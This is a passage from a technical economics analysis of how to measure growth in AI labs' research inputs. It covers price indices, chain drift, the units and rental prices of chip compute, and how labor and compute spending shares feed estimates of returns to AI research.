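The first bracket is the growth of an input price index, and the second is g_R, the growth of research input. Subtracting the price index's growth from spending growth therefore gives g_R. This method is useful when a company discloses its research budget but not its headcount or chip-hours, though calculating the price index still requires the spending shares.

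In the example, spending rose fivefold. Wages rose 25 percent and the price of compute fell 25 percent, so a Törnqvist price index with the average shares falls by 9 percent, to 0.908. Dividing 5 by 0.908 gives a quantity index of 5.50. This differs slightly from the 5.47 calculated directly from the quantities because a Törnqvist price index times a Törnqvist quantity index need not equal the change in spending. As Oulton explains, the equality always holds for Divisia indices, and also for Fisher indices.

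Using the wrong price index causes a much larger error. Deflating by wages alone would make R grow 4-fold, and deflating by compute prices alone would make it grow 6.7-fold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that no existing deflator suits AI research, because compute prices fall rapidly and wages do not. They ask labs to publish their annual research spending and their own deflator. That deflator also depends on the unit in which the lab prices its compute.

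### The estimate for AI research

Cunningham and colleagues round the growth of both labor and compute to a tripling each year, so g_R is ln 3 whatever the cost shares are. Their labor figure draws on estimates that headcount at leading labs grew two- to threefold a year. Their compute figure comes from the growth of the world's AI chip capacity, about 3.3-fold a year, so they implicitly assume that experiments use a constant fraction of that capacity.

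The rounding matters, however. If staff doubles each year and compute grows 3.3-fold, R grows 2.4-fold at a compute share of one third and 2.8-fold at two thirds. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, the returns to research effort would be 1.28 and 1.07 respectively, compared with 1 in Cunningham and colleagues.

The full formula has a third term, S_K·g_K, for inference compute. Cunningham and colleagues omit it because they have no data on its share of spending and believe that share is still low. They also note that their figure for algorithmic efficiency growth comes from a 2024 study, which predates heavy compute use by coding agents. The ratio of that growth rate to g_R is meaningful only if both cover the same period, so adding the recent surge in inference compute to g_R alone would make the returns look too low.

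### Adding inference compute as a new input

OpenAI reported the 100-fold rise in the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference without publishing the share itself. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, because it cannot exceed 100 percent. OpenAI also cautioned that such adoption figures do not measure research progress on their own.

A 100-fold rise in six months is an annual growth rate of 9.2, compared with 1.1 for the other inputs. At that pace, each percentage point of research spending that goes to inference adds about 0.08 to g_R. No lab has published inference's share of research spending, but a share of 14 percent would make g_R twice the figure that Cunningham and colleagues use.

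The Törnqvist formula can also greatly overstate growth when an input starts from almost nothing. Suppose a lab spends $99.9 million on staff and experiments in each of two half-years and raises its spending on inference from $0.1 million to $10 million, while all prices stay the same. Total spending rises from $100 million to $109.9 million, so by deflated spending, R grows by 9.9 percent. But inference grows by a factor of 100, and its share of spending rises from 0.1 to 9.1 percent, an average of 4.6 percent. The Törnqvist index therefore grows by a factor of 100^0.046, or 1.24, which is growth of 24 percent.

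The error arises because inference's share stays near zero for most of the increase and then climbs steeply. A straight line between the two end points therefore lies far above the true curve. Chaining the index over shorter steps reduces the error. If inference spending grows at a steady rate and the lab links six monthly indices, the result is 10.3 percent. A Fisher index gives 9.9 percent even in a single step, because prices did not change.

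Economists had a similar problem with new consumer goods. Diewert describes how Alfred Marshall proposed chaining in 1887 so that a new product could enter the index while it was still scarce and expensive, and the index would include the later fall in its price. John Maynard Keynes objected that chaining would still leave out the benefit of having the product at all. In 1940 John Hicks proposed a theoretical solution, which was to assign the product a price for the period before it existed, equal to the price at which demand for it would have been just zero. For AI research, that would be the lowest price at which a lab would have bought no inference for research. Nobody has observed this price, and a Törnqvist index cannot start from a quantity of zero anyway, because the growth rate would be infinite.

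An index that counts inference compute also leaves out improvements in the AI systems that run on it. Cunningham and colleagues include these as a separate term. They write the effective number of AI researchers as K·C^q, where K is inference compute, C is AI capability and q determines how many additional systems an improvement in capability is equivalent to. Estimates of q range from 0.15 to 0.3 when C is the exponential of Epoch AI's capabilities index, so a one-point gain on that index is equivalent to 16 to 35 percent more inference compute. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. By this formula, each chip-hour of inference supplies between 11 and about 120 times as much AI labor with Opus 4.8 as with 3.7 Sonnet. The range is very uncertain because the estimates of q combine two studies that used different tasks and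 different generations of models.

In this approach, the elasticity of R with respect to capability is q·S_K, so it rises with inference's share of spending. It would reach the 15 percent per point that Cunningham and colleagues require for self-sustaining acceleration only if inference accounted for at least half of all research spending.

A Divisia index gives the same result whether inference is a separate input or part of labor. A modeler can first combine people and AI systems into an index of L, using their shares of labor spending, and then combine L with E. Oulton proves that this two-step calculation gives the same result as a single step. However, the units used for AI labor do affect the result. If the modeler measures AI labor by the work it can do instead of the chip-hours it uses, L grows faster as the systems improve.

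Better AI systems can also take over tasks that only people could do before. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as a range of tasks, of which AI can do a fraction α. Tadepalli's R includes only human researchers and AI labor, without experiments:

R = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

X is AI labor measured in researcher-equivalents, H is human labor, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The formula applies when α is at most X/(H + X). As α rises, weight moves from people to AI, and spending shares would change even if both inputs stayed constant.

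With ten units of AI labor for each unit of human labor and σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, raising α from 50 to 75 percent increases R from 4.3 to 9.0. A share-weighted index would show no growth, because neither input grew. The index's derivation assumes that R changes only when its inputs change, but in this model R also changes when AI learns to do more of the work.

### Path dependence and chain drift

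A Divisia index can depend on the path that prices and quantities take between two dates, as well as on their values at each end. Jorgenson and Griliches point out that the index can end higher or lower than it began even if every price and quantity returns to its starting value.

For example, a lab might keep its staff constant while its experiment compute quadruples when a new cluster opens, halves when a final training run begins, and halves again when the lab moves more chips to serving users. Suppose compute's share of research spending is 50 percent at first, 70 percent at the peak, 40 percent after the first cut and 50 percent at the end. A chained Törnqvist index multiplies R by 4^0.6, then by 0.5^0.55, then by 0.5^0.45. The product is 1.15, so the index shows a 15 percent rise in research input, although staff, experiment compute and compute's share of spending are the same at the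 end as at the start.

Economists call this chain drift. It could not have happened here if compute's share had depended only on the amount of compute per researcher. With a translog function, for instance, the share at the middle level of compute would have been 60 percent, and the three steps would have canceled out. In general, the path does not matter if returns to scale are constant, the buyer optimizes throughout, and the function stays the same, as Oulton explains, citing Hulten (1973). These conditions can fail if a chip shortage makes the price of compute differ from its value to research, or if a new technique makes experiments more informative.

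Chain drift is mainly a problem when inputs fluctuate. Diewert notes that chaining biases results when data oscillate around constant values, but brings the results of different index formulas closer together when prices and quantities follow steady trends. Staff and total compute at AI labs have risen steadily, which favors chaining. Experiment compute within a single lab may not, because the same chips alternate between experiments and final training runs. Annual averages would smooth out much of that movement, but a new input such as inference needs shorter intervals. A chained annual Fisher index is a reasonable compromise because it is less sensitive than the Törnqvist to an input that starts with a tiny share.

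### Past shares and large changes

Past spending shares describe the mixes of labor and compute that a lab has already used. Suppose the lab in the earlier example spends 25 percent of its research budget on labor at the second date, then automates research so that labor grows 100-fold while experiment compute stays constant. The results below come from three CES functions that all match the 25 percent share.

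| σ | R after 1% more labor | R after 100 times the labor | Labor's share afterwards, at cost-minimizing prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.25% | 1.33-fold | 0.3% |
| 1 | +0.25% | 3.2-fold | 25% |
| 2 | +0.25% | 10.6-fold | 77% |

The three functions give the same answer for a small change but very different answers for a large one. If the lab made the change gradually, its accounts would show labor's share falling, staying constant or rising, depending on the function, and a Divisia index would follow the correct path in each case. But the lab would have those accounts only after the change. Oulton reports a similar view from the economists Baqaee and Farhi, who argue that prediction requires estimates of the underlying parameters, while the Divisia approach can only analyze the past.

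Cunningham and colleagues would measure today's elasticities directly, while Tadepalli derives them from the model of tasks. Deriving them this way requires more assumptions but makes better use of historical data.

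## Units and prices for experiment compute

Spending on experiment compute is pE, where E is the quantity of compute and p is its price per unit. A modeler can count E in chip-hours, operations or another unit. If p is the price of that same unit, total spending is the same, so the choice of unit doesn't affect compute's cost share. The choice does affect the growth rate g_E, because a dollar spent on newer chips usually buys fewer chip-hours but more operations.

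### One budget in several units

Suppose a lab spends $100 million on experiment compute in each of two years. In the first year it rents Nvidia's H100 chips at $2 an hour. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations (additions or multiplications of 16-bit numbers) per second. In the second year the lab rents a hypothetical newer chip that is 2.5 times as fast, at $4 an hour. Consumer prices rise 3 percent between the two years. The last column shows how research input R changes if the staff stays constant and the compute weight γ is 2/3.

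| Unit of E | First year | Second year | Change in E | Change in R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current dollars | $100 million | $100 million | 0% | 0% |
| Dollars adjusted for consumer prices | $100 million | $97 million | −3% | −2% |
| Chip-hours | 50 million | 25 million | −50% | −37% |
| H100-equivalent hours | 50 million | 62.5 million | +25% | +16% |
| Operations performed (40%, then 35% of peak) | 7.2 × 10^25 | 7.9 × 10^25 | +9% | +6% |
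| Peak operations, if the lab switches to 8-bit numbers | 1.8 × 10^26 | 4.5 × 10^26 | +150% | +84% |

H100-equivalents convert each chip into the number of H100s with the same peak speed. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's computing capacity use this unit. Chip-hours are easier to count, but they count an hour on an old chip the same as an hour on a new one, so they are suitable only when a lab's chips stay the same. The number of operations performed is closest to what an experiment uses, but labs rarely publish it. Outsiders usually estimate it from peak speed and an assumed utilization rate, which is the fraction of peak speed that a chip reaches in practice.

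Measuring compute in dollars at constant prices still requires choosing a unit, because the deflator is an index of prices per unit. Dividing spending by an index of prices per chip-hour gives the growth of chip-hours, and dividing it by an index of prices per operation gives the growth of operations.

### The cost of using a chip for a year

The price in a cost share is the cost of using a chip for a period, not the cost of buying it. A chip bought this year will run experiments for several years, so counting the whole purchase now would make compute's share too high this year and too low later. For a rented chip the right price is the rent. For an owned chip, economists calculate a user cost:

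u = P·(i + δ + π) + m

P is the purchase price, i the interest rate, δ the fraction of the chip's value lost each year to wear and failures, π the rate at which the price of an equivalent new chip falls, and m the cost of power. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper on measuring AI in national accounts, uses a similar formula but puts a minus sign before π. The standard version in the paper's footnote implies a plus sign, because a fall in the price is a loss to the owner.

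For example, assume that a chip and its share of the server and network cost $40,000.

| Component | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | 7% of $40,000 | $2,800 |
| Wear and failures | 10% of $40,000 | $4,000 |
| Falling price of equivalent chips | 20% of $40,000 | $8,000 |
| Power | 1.5 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.08 | $1,050 |
| Total | | $15,850 |

That is $1.81 per hour of use if the chip runs all year, and $2.26 if it is idle a fifth of the time. Half of the total is the value the chip loses as newer chips come out, which does not appear on any invoice. Counting only interest and power would give $0.44 an hour.

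The user cost of a chip also depends on the cost of borrowing. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two companies that sell access to the same Nvidia chips but borrow at 7 percent and 15 percent. In the example, the higher rate raises the user cost by 20 percent, to $2.17 an hour, although the chip performs no more operations.

### When rent and user cost differ

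In a competitive market, chip owners charge rents equal to the chips' user cost. Bontadini and colleagues conclude that rents and purchase prices then fall at the same rate, as long as interest and depreciation rates stay constant. In that case, a modeler could use whichever series was available.

The two differed greatly in 2026. CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news portal, estimates that a cloud provider recovers the cost of its chips in about nine months. At the example's $1.81 an hour, recovering the purchase price would take 2.7 years.

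A shortage can move rent and user cost in opposite directions. If equivalent chips stopped getting cheaper, the owner in the example would avoid the $8,000 loss and the user cost would fall to 90 cents an hour, while scarcity pushed rents up. A lab that owns its chips should then value them at the market rent, because it could have rented out the hours it spends on experiments. *The Great GPU Shortage*, a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes companies already subletting parts of the clusters they had rented.

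Market rent depends on the length of the contract. In *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million a year per megawatt of AI data center, and five-year contracts brought in between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. Building costs spread over five years were between $8.6 million and $11.4 million. SemiAnalysis' figures for large clusters imply about 480 Nvidia GB300 chips per megawatt. At that density, the short contracts cost about $9.50 per chip-hour and the five-year ones between $2.30 and $4.45.

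This price range has a large effect on the cost share. If a lab pays its researchers $100 million a year and uses 10 megawatts for experiments, compute's share is 57 percent at $13.45 million per megawatt, the average that Cape Fear Advisors calculated for one provider's five-year contracts. At the short-term price, compute's share is 80 percent, so labor's weight falls from 43 to 20 percent with no change in staff or chips.

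SemiAnalysis reports that AI labs dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts but have been supplementing them with shorter ones. The long-term price is therefore closer to what labs pay on average, and to what they compare with the cost of hiring when they plan several years ahead. The short-term price is closer to the cost of adding one more chip this quarter.

### Adjusting for quality

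Price per operation accounts for differences in chip speed, but operations on different chips are not equally useful. For example, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures peak speed with 32-bit numbers per dollar of purchase price, adjusted for consumer price inflation. Our World in Data notes that modern training usually uses shorter number formats, which run faster, and that its prices exclude electricity, cooling and infrastructure. If a new chip doubles 32-bit speed and quadruples 16-bit speed at the same price, the series shows performance per dollar doubling, although it would quadruple for a lab training in 16 bits.

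Counting the fastest available format has the opposite effect. In the budget example, the switch to 8-bit numbers raised peak operations by 150 percent. If half of the chip time had to stay in 16 bits because some experiments failed in the shorter format, the increase would be 88 percent. Even that figure is right only if an 8-bit operation, which carries less information, is worth as much to an experiment as a 16-bit one.

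An operation count does not include memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. An experiment that needs 120 gigabytes fits on one H200 but has to be split across two H100s. If the H200 rents for more, its price per operation is higher, so a lab that switches to it appears to get less compute for its money when it may be getting more.

Peak speed overstates the growth of usable compute if faster chips spend more time waiting for data, as in the example, where utilization dropped from 40 to 35 percent. It understates growth if engineers raise utilization. A modeler who counts such an improvement in E must leave it out of algorithmic efficiency A, or the same gain will appear as both an input to research and a result of it.

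The right adjustment also depends on what the chips are used for. SemiAnalysis notes that serving very large models works best on the newest systems, such as racks of 72 linked GB300 chips, while H100s can still offer the best price-performance for training. An H100-equivalent calculated from serving speed would therefore overstate how much the newer systems add to experiments that consist of training runs.

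Statisticians have two standard ways of adjusting prices for quality. One is to track the price of an unchanged product. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes separate indices of this kind for the H100, A100 and B200, in dollars per chip-hour. Such an index does not reflect the saving when a lab switches to a better chip. In the budget example, if the H100 stayed at $2 and the newer chip at $4 for years, both indices would be flat, even though switching reduces the price per operation by 20 percent.

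The other way is a hedonic index, which estimates from market data how much buyers pay for each feature, such as speed or memory, and removes the part of a price change that better features explain. Bontadini and colleagues argue that this method needs a stable list of measurable features and is therefore poorly suited to AI models, which often improve in jumps. The method is easier to apply to chips, since their speed and memory are published, though each new number format adds a feature with no price history.

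### The price series of Whitfill and Wu

Whitfill and Wu needed a compute price for every company and year in their data, which cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took chip rental rates collected by Epoch AI and matched each company with its cloud provider, for example OpenAI with Microsoft Azure. They assigned each company the chips it was probably using each year, such as A100s for OpenAI in 2022 and H100s in 2024.

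To adjust for quality, they converted each rent into operations per dollar by multiplying the chip's operations per second by 3,600 and dividing by its hourly rent in 2023 dollars. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second and rents for $2 an hour provides 1.8 × 10^18 operations per dollar. Their price of compute is the inverse, in dollars per operation.

Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the mix of chips involves guesswork. The guesses determine when the price falls, because a company's price per operation changes in a single step when it moves from one chip generation to the next. If the newer chip is three times as fast and rents for twice as much, the price per operation drops by a third in the year the modeler assumes the company switched.

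AI companies also own many of their chips. Whitfill and Wu argue that the cost of owning chips should match the rental rate in a competitive market, but that the chip market is not competitive because Nvidia has such a large share. They still use rental rates because Epoch AI found that rental rates and ownership costs give fairly similar prices.

Rents can still be the right price when Nvidia has market power, because a lab that pays Nvidia's margin, directly or through its cloud provider, takes that margin into account when it chooses between chips and staff. The case for using rents is weaker for DeepMind, whose parent company, Google, designs its own chips and can obtain them without paying Nvidia's margin. But the relevant cost of a DeepMind experiment still includes any rent that Google gives up by not offering the chips to outside customers.

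Cloud providers also charge very different prices. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100 prices ranging from $1.38 an hour at small providers to $12.29 at the largest clouds. If a lab always pays 40 percent of its provider's posted rate, using posted rates distorts the cost share but not the growth of prices. If the discount changes over time, it distorts both. According to SemiAnalysis, posted rates often change only after contract prices do.

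The choice of price series can change the main result. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, their baseline estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which implies that labor and compute are slight complements rather than strong substitutes.

### Chip rents in 2025 and 2026

GPU rental prices fell through much of 2025 and then rose sharply. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, reports that an H100 index from the data firm Silicon Data fell 23 percent, from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. Crosley's headline figure is a 64 percent drop from a peak of $8, but that peak is far above the index, so the figure exaggerates the fall in the typical customer's price.

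According to SemiAnalysis, the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. That increase cut what $100 million could buy from 59 million H100-hours to 43 million. Demand for AI agents and other services had used up the spare capacity, although many observers had expected H100 rents to keep falling as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived. By mid-October 2026, the median advertised rate was $3.53 an hour, 29 percent above the transaction price of $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

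*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) found that the median posted rental rate for the newest generation of GPUs rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the rate for the oldest generation fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The increase for the newest generation partly reflects changes in which chips were listed, because the median covers whatever providers list each month and the group ranges from a gaming card to Nvidia's B300.

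In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter *AI* that SpaceX cut its rate for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 an hour. Broader indices showed no collapse. In one cited by CFi.CN, the B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from $6.38 to $8.92 over the three months to early December, so SpaceX's reduced rate was still above that index's average.

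A B200 performs about 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100. Over those three months, it rented for between 2.3 and 3.3 times the H100's October transaction price. This rough comparison suggests that a 16-bit operation cost at least as much on the B200 as on the H100. Customers were probably paying for the B200's memory and its faster arithmetic in shorter number formats, which a count of 16-bit operations leaves out.

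### Price indices for AI capital

Economists have also begun to build price indices for AI model services. Bontadini and colleagues collected the prices of 21 model releases between March 2023 and March 2026. Their basic index tracks the price per token (about three quarters of a word) and falls 24.5 percent a year. A second index divides each price by the model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index and falls 38.5 percent a year. The estimates are imprecise because there are so few observations. The 95 percent interval for the second index is an annual fall of 14 to 56 percent.

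The quality-adjusted decline of 38.5 percent a year is steeper than the growth in the quality score implies. Dividing by the score should speed up the decline by exactly the score's growth rate. Bontadini and colleagues describe growth of 8 points a year until April 2024 and 15 afterwards, which is only about 9 percent a year when the typical score is 130 to 150. That would make the adjusted decline about 31 percent a year.

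The scale also has an arbitrary zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, a difference of 15 percent. If zero were set 100 points higher, the scores would be 30 and 50, and the same 20-point difference would be 67 percent.

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports a much faster decline for a different quantity, the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks, which has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. The Axios article *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) notes that token prices and chip rents moved in opposite directions in 2026.

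Neither kind of model price is a suitable deflator for experiment compute, E. The deflator must reflect only gains from better chips, but both prices fall partly because algorithms improve. Deflating chip spending by them would therefore count algorithmic efficiency as growth in research input. Bontadini and colleagues want their index to include gains from better models too, because they are measuring what AI delivers to its users.

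### How a deflator error changes g_R

Cunningham and colleagues complain that no existing deflator suits AI research. Their complaint applies even more to 2026, when compute prices rose for much of the year and a deflator that assumed a steady fall would have moved in the wrong direction.

When a modeler calculates g_R by subtracting input price growth from spending growth, an error in the compute price passes through in proportion to compute's share:

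error in g_R = −S_E × error in g_p

If the modeler assumes that compute prices were constant when they fell by 25 percent, the error in g_p is 0.29. At a compute share of 2/3, this makes g_R 0.19 too low, which understates the growth of R by 17 percent. At a share of 1/3, the error in g_R is half as large.

The table below applies several of the price changes above to a lab whose research spending triples in a year while wages rise 10 percent. It treats each change as if it had taken one year, uses a compute share of 2/3, and assumes algorithmic efficiency triples.

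| Price used to deflate compute | Change in price | Growth of R | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year H100 contracts, October 2025 to March 2026 | +38% | 2.3-fold | 1.29 |
| Constant price | 0% | 2.9-fold | 1.03 |
| H100 index, September 2024 to June 2025 | −23% | 3.5-fold | 0.89 |
| Capability-adjusted token price | −38.5% | 4.0-fold | 0.79 |
| Cost of a given level of AI performance | −92% | 16-fold | 0.40 |

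The last two rows show the effect of using a model price by mistake. In the other rows, the estimated returns to all research input range from below 1 to well above it, depending on the compute price. But with a labor weight of 1/3, returns to labor alone are only 0.43 even in the first row, so at this compute share the model would not predict a runaway with chips held constant under any of these deflators.

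## Whether spending shares measure what each input contributes

The calculations so far mostly use an assumed labor share of research spending. Published accounts imply values from 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the company and on which costs count as labor and as experiment compute. Even an accurate share equals labor's output elasticity only under ideal conditions, which do not hold when AI companies buy chips or hire researchers.

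### Published spending figures

Modelers most often use OpenAI's figures for 2024. Salaries of $700 million and research compute of $1 billion make labor's share 0.7/1.7, or 0.41. But OpenAI amortized the research compute over several years, charging only part of its cost to 2024. Epoch AI assumes a two-year schedule and estimates the actual spending at $2 billion. This figure is more suitable for a cost share, because R in 2024 depends on the experiments OpenAI ran that year, regardless of when it records their cost. Using $2 billion lowers labor's share to 0.7/2.7, or 0.26.

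OpenAI spent another $3 billion on what it called training. Much of this probably paid for experiments, since the final runs of released models cost only about $500 million. Outsiders do not know how OpenAI separates training from research, so Epoch AI combines them into $5 billion of research and development (R&D) compute. Labor's share is 0.12 if the whole $5 billion counts as compute, and only 0.13 if the final runs are left out. OpenAI's totals for training and research come from documents it showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs from the likely size of each run and the price of chip time.

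Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed both kinds of spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI compiled their figures, along with press reports of Anthropic's finances in 2025.

| Company and period | Labor | Compute | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $700 million | $1 billion (research, amortized) | 0.41 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $700 million | $2 billion (research, as spent) | 0.26 |
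| OpenAI, 2024 | $700 million | $4.5 billion (R&D without final runs) | 0.13 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $700 million | $5 billion (all R&D) | 0.12 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | up to $2.9 billion | $4.1 billion (all R&D) | up to 0.41 |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $48 million | $142 million (all R&D) | 0.25 |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $72 million | $183 million (all R&D) | 0.28 |

Anthropic's $2.9 billion covers all its non-compute spending, including rent and marketing, so its true labor share is probably well below 0.41. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai include stock awards but cover all employees. If only half of these staff costs were for research, their labor shares would be 0.14 and 0.16.

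Removing final training runs instead raises the labor shares, to 0.30 for MiniMax and 0.31 for Z.ai. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that these runs took 23 percent of MiniMax's R&D compute spending and 12 percent of Z.ai's. They also give MiniMax's R&D compute spending as $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, almost exactly what Epoch AI reports for nine months. If the amount covers twelve months, MiniMax's labor share is even higher.

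For an earlier period, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went to researchers' salaries.

The latest figures are less complete. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI projected about $9 billion of R&D compute for 2025. If its payroll doubled along with its headcount, labor's share was 0.13, almost the same as in 2024. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion a year earlier, according to Sacra's investor profile *Anthropic*. That total includes the cost of serving customers, so labor's share of research spending can't be calculated from it, but the increase suggests that the share may be falling. With headcount growing 2.4-fold a year and compute spending about fourfold, pay per employee would have to rise by two thirds every year to keep the ratio of payroll to compute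 constant.

With the growth rates Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, labor alone could produce a runaway only if its weight were above 0.84. None of these shares is close to that, so the accounting disputes matter less for whether labor alone could produce a runaway than for how much automation would increase R. Ten times the labor multiplies R by 2.6 at a weight of 0.41 and by 1.3 at 0.12.

### A mismatch by a factor of nine

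In an online discussion of Whitfill and Wu's work, a commenter objected that AI companies' spending does not match what researchers and chips seem to contribute. The commenter guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its research output 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would raise it only 1.18-fold. These guesses imply elasticities of 0.58 for labor and 0.24 for compute, a ratio of about 2.5. But the commenter also guessed that Anthropic spends only 0.28 times as much on researchers as on research compute. If Anthropic minimized its costs, the two ratios would be equal, but they differ by a factor of about nine. Labor's weight would be 0.71 based on the guesses about output and 0.22 based on the guess about spending.

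A different index would not remove the mismatch, because cost minimization makes the ratio of the inputs' elasticities equal to the ratio of spending on them under Cobb-Douglas, CES or any other smooth formula. This holds whether or not returns to scale are constant. The commenter therefore suspected that one of the method's assumptions was wrong, and offered several possible reasons.

Whitfill replied that the best available data were OpenAI's $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for compute, which give a spending ratio of 0.7. This reduces the mismatch from a factor of nine to 3.6. However, comparing the same salaries with $4.5 billion of R&D compute would increase it to 16. Whitfill agreed that costs may not rise in proportion to quantities. Each new employee may cost more when a company grows quickly, while chips may be discounted in large orders, and both effects may have changed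 over the years. Whitfill agreed that this would also bias estimates of the elasticity of substitution.

The mismatch could also mean that the commenter's guesses about output are wrong. The labor weights in METR's forecasting model, 0.12 to 0.35, are educated guesses too, and they fit the spending data well. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheap way to get better numbers: ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. The commenter's guesses imply that doubling both would produce 1.77 times as much progress. Managers' answers would still be opinions, but they would not depend on prices or accounting rules. Randomized experiments like those Ho and Whitfill propose would measure the effects directly but would cost more.

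### Why shares and elasticities diverge

A spending share is a poor measure of an elasticity if the last unit of an input is worth more or less to the company than its recorded price. Let v_L be the value of one more unit of labor divided by its recorded price, and v_E the same ratio for compute. Then

(elasticity of labor) / (elasticity of compute) = (v_L / v_E) × (wL / pE)

where wL is recorded spending on labor and pE is recorded spending on compute. The ideal case is v_L = v_E. To explain a mismatch of nine, an extra dollar of labor would have to be worth nine times as much as an extra dollar of compute.

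Chip rationing makes v_E larger, so the spending share overstates labor's weight. A company that cannot buy all the chips it wants at the going price would gain more from another chip than the chip costs. If chips were worth twice their price to OpenAI in 2024, its labor weight would be 0.26 instead of 0.41. Anthropic's purchases in 2026 suggest that scarcity matters. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company bought $5 billion of expensive short-term compute in the third quarter, which turned the previous quarter's $974 million operating profit into a $567 million loss.

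The same problem is hard to see in average prices when a company combines cheap long-term contracts with expensive short-term ones. Suppose a lab pays $100 million in salaries, $50 million for chips on a long contract and $100 million for the same number of chips on a short one. Labor's share of spending is 40 percent. But the lab was willing to pay the short-term price for its last chips. At that price all its compute is worth $200 million, and labor's weight falls to 33 percent. Scarcity implies that companies value compute even more than their spending suggests, which makes the commenter's mismatch harder to explain.

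Supplier markups do not by themselves bias the weights, because a lab takes Nvidia's margin into account when it chooses between chips and staff. A modeler who replaced the full price with the cost of making the chips would overstate labor's weight. Discounts for large orders make labor's weight too low, because an additional chip then costs less than the average one, but the effect is probably small. If the price falls by 1 percent for every 10 percent more chips, an additional chip costs 90 percent of the average price, and correcting for this raises OpenAI's labor weight from 0.41 to 0.44. The commenter also mentioned partnerships such as Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, in which compute may not be priced at market rates. If a lab records such compute at more than it would have paid for it, labor's weight is too low.

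Equity pay has a much larger effect. OpenAI's $700 million covers only salaries, which Whitfill and Wu assume are 40 percent of total compensation. That would put OpenAI's labor cost at $1.75 billion. Labor's share is then 0.64 if compute cost $1 billion, 0.47 if it cost $2 billion and 0.28 if it cost $4.5 billion. Omitting equity therefore makes the labor weight much too low, but counting every gain in the share price would make it too high. The relevant cost is what a company must offer to hire or keep a researcher now, which excludes gains on shares that employees already own outright.

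Limits on hiring and onboarding also make the labor weight too low. A new researcher takes up recruiters' and managers' time and may slow down colleagues for months, so a company stops hiring even though another researcher would still contribute more than their salary. If hiring a researcher who stays for three years costs an extra year's pay, labor costs a third more than the payroll, and OpenAI's labor weight would rise from 0.41 to 0.48. To explain the whole factor of nine, each researcher would have to cost nine times their pay, which is implausible.

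Companies pay for some compute before they need it, perhaps to be ready when AI systems can do more of the research. Counting idle or reserved chips as this year's experiment compute makes the labor share too low. If a fifth of OpenAI's $5 billion had paid for such capacity, the labor share would be 0.15 instead of 0.12. Counting future commitments as current spending could cause a far larger error. Anthropic has about $895 billion of these commitments, according to Sacra, of which $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Including them all would bring the labor share close to zero. Amortization makes the labor share too high when research spending is growing, because it postpones the cost of compute that the company has already used.

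Research and products often share the same chips, and most companies' spending on chips has grown partly because customers pay to use their models. Counting compute for customers as research makes labor's weight too low, while counting sales and support staff as researchers makes it too high. For Anthropic in 2025, the upper limit on labor's weight would fall from 0.41 to 0.30 if the company's $2.7 billion of compute for customers counted as research. Some costs can't be divided cleanly, because a large training run can test a new method and also produce a model that the company sells.

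Sharing chips between research and customers also changes what an experiment costs. At night, when fewer customers are online, a lab can run experiments on chips that would otherwise be idle. The extra cost is little more than the power, so the average price overstates the value of the last experiment, and labor's weight comes out too low. When customers are waiting, an experiment costs the company the revenue from serving them. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its compute and infrastructure expense, so the lost revenue may exceed the price of the chips. If it does, labor's weight comes out too high, as it does with rationing.

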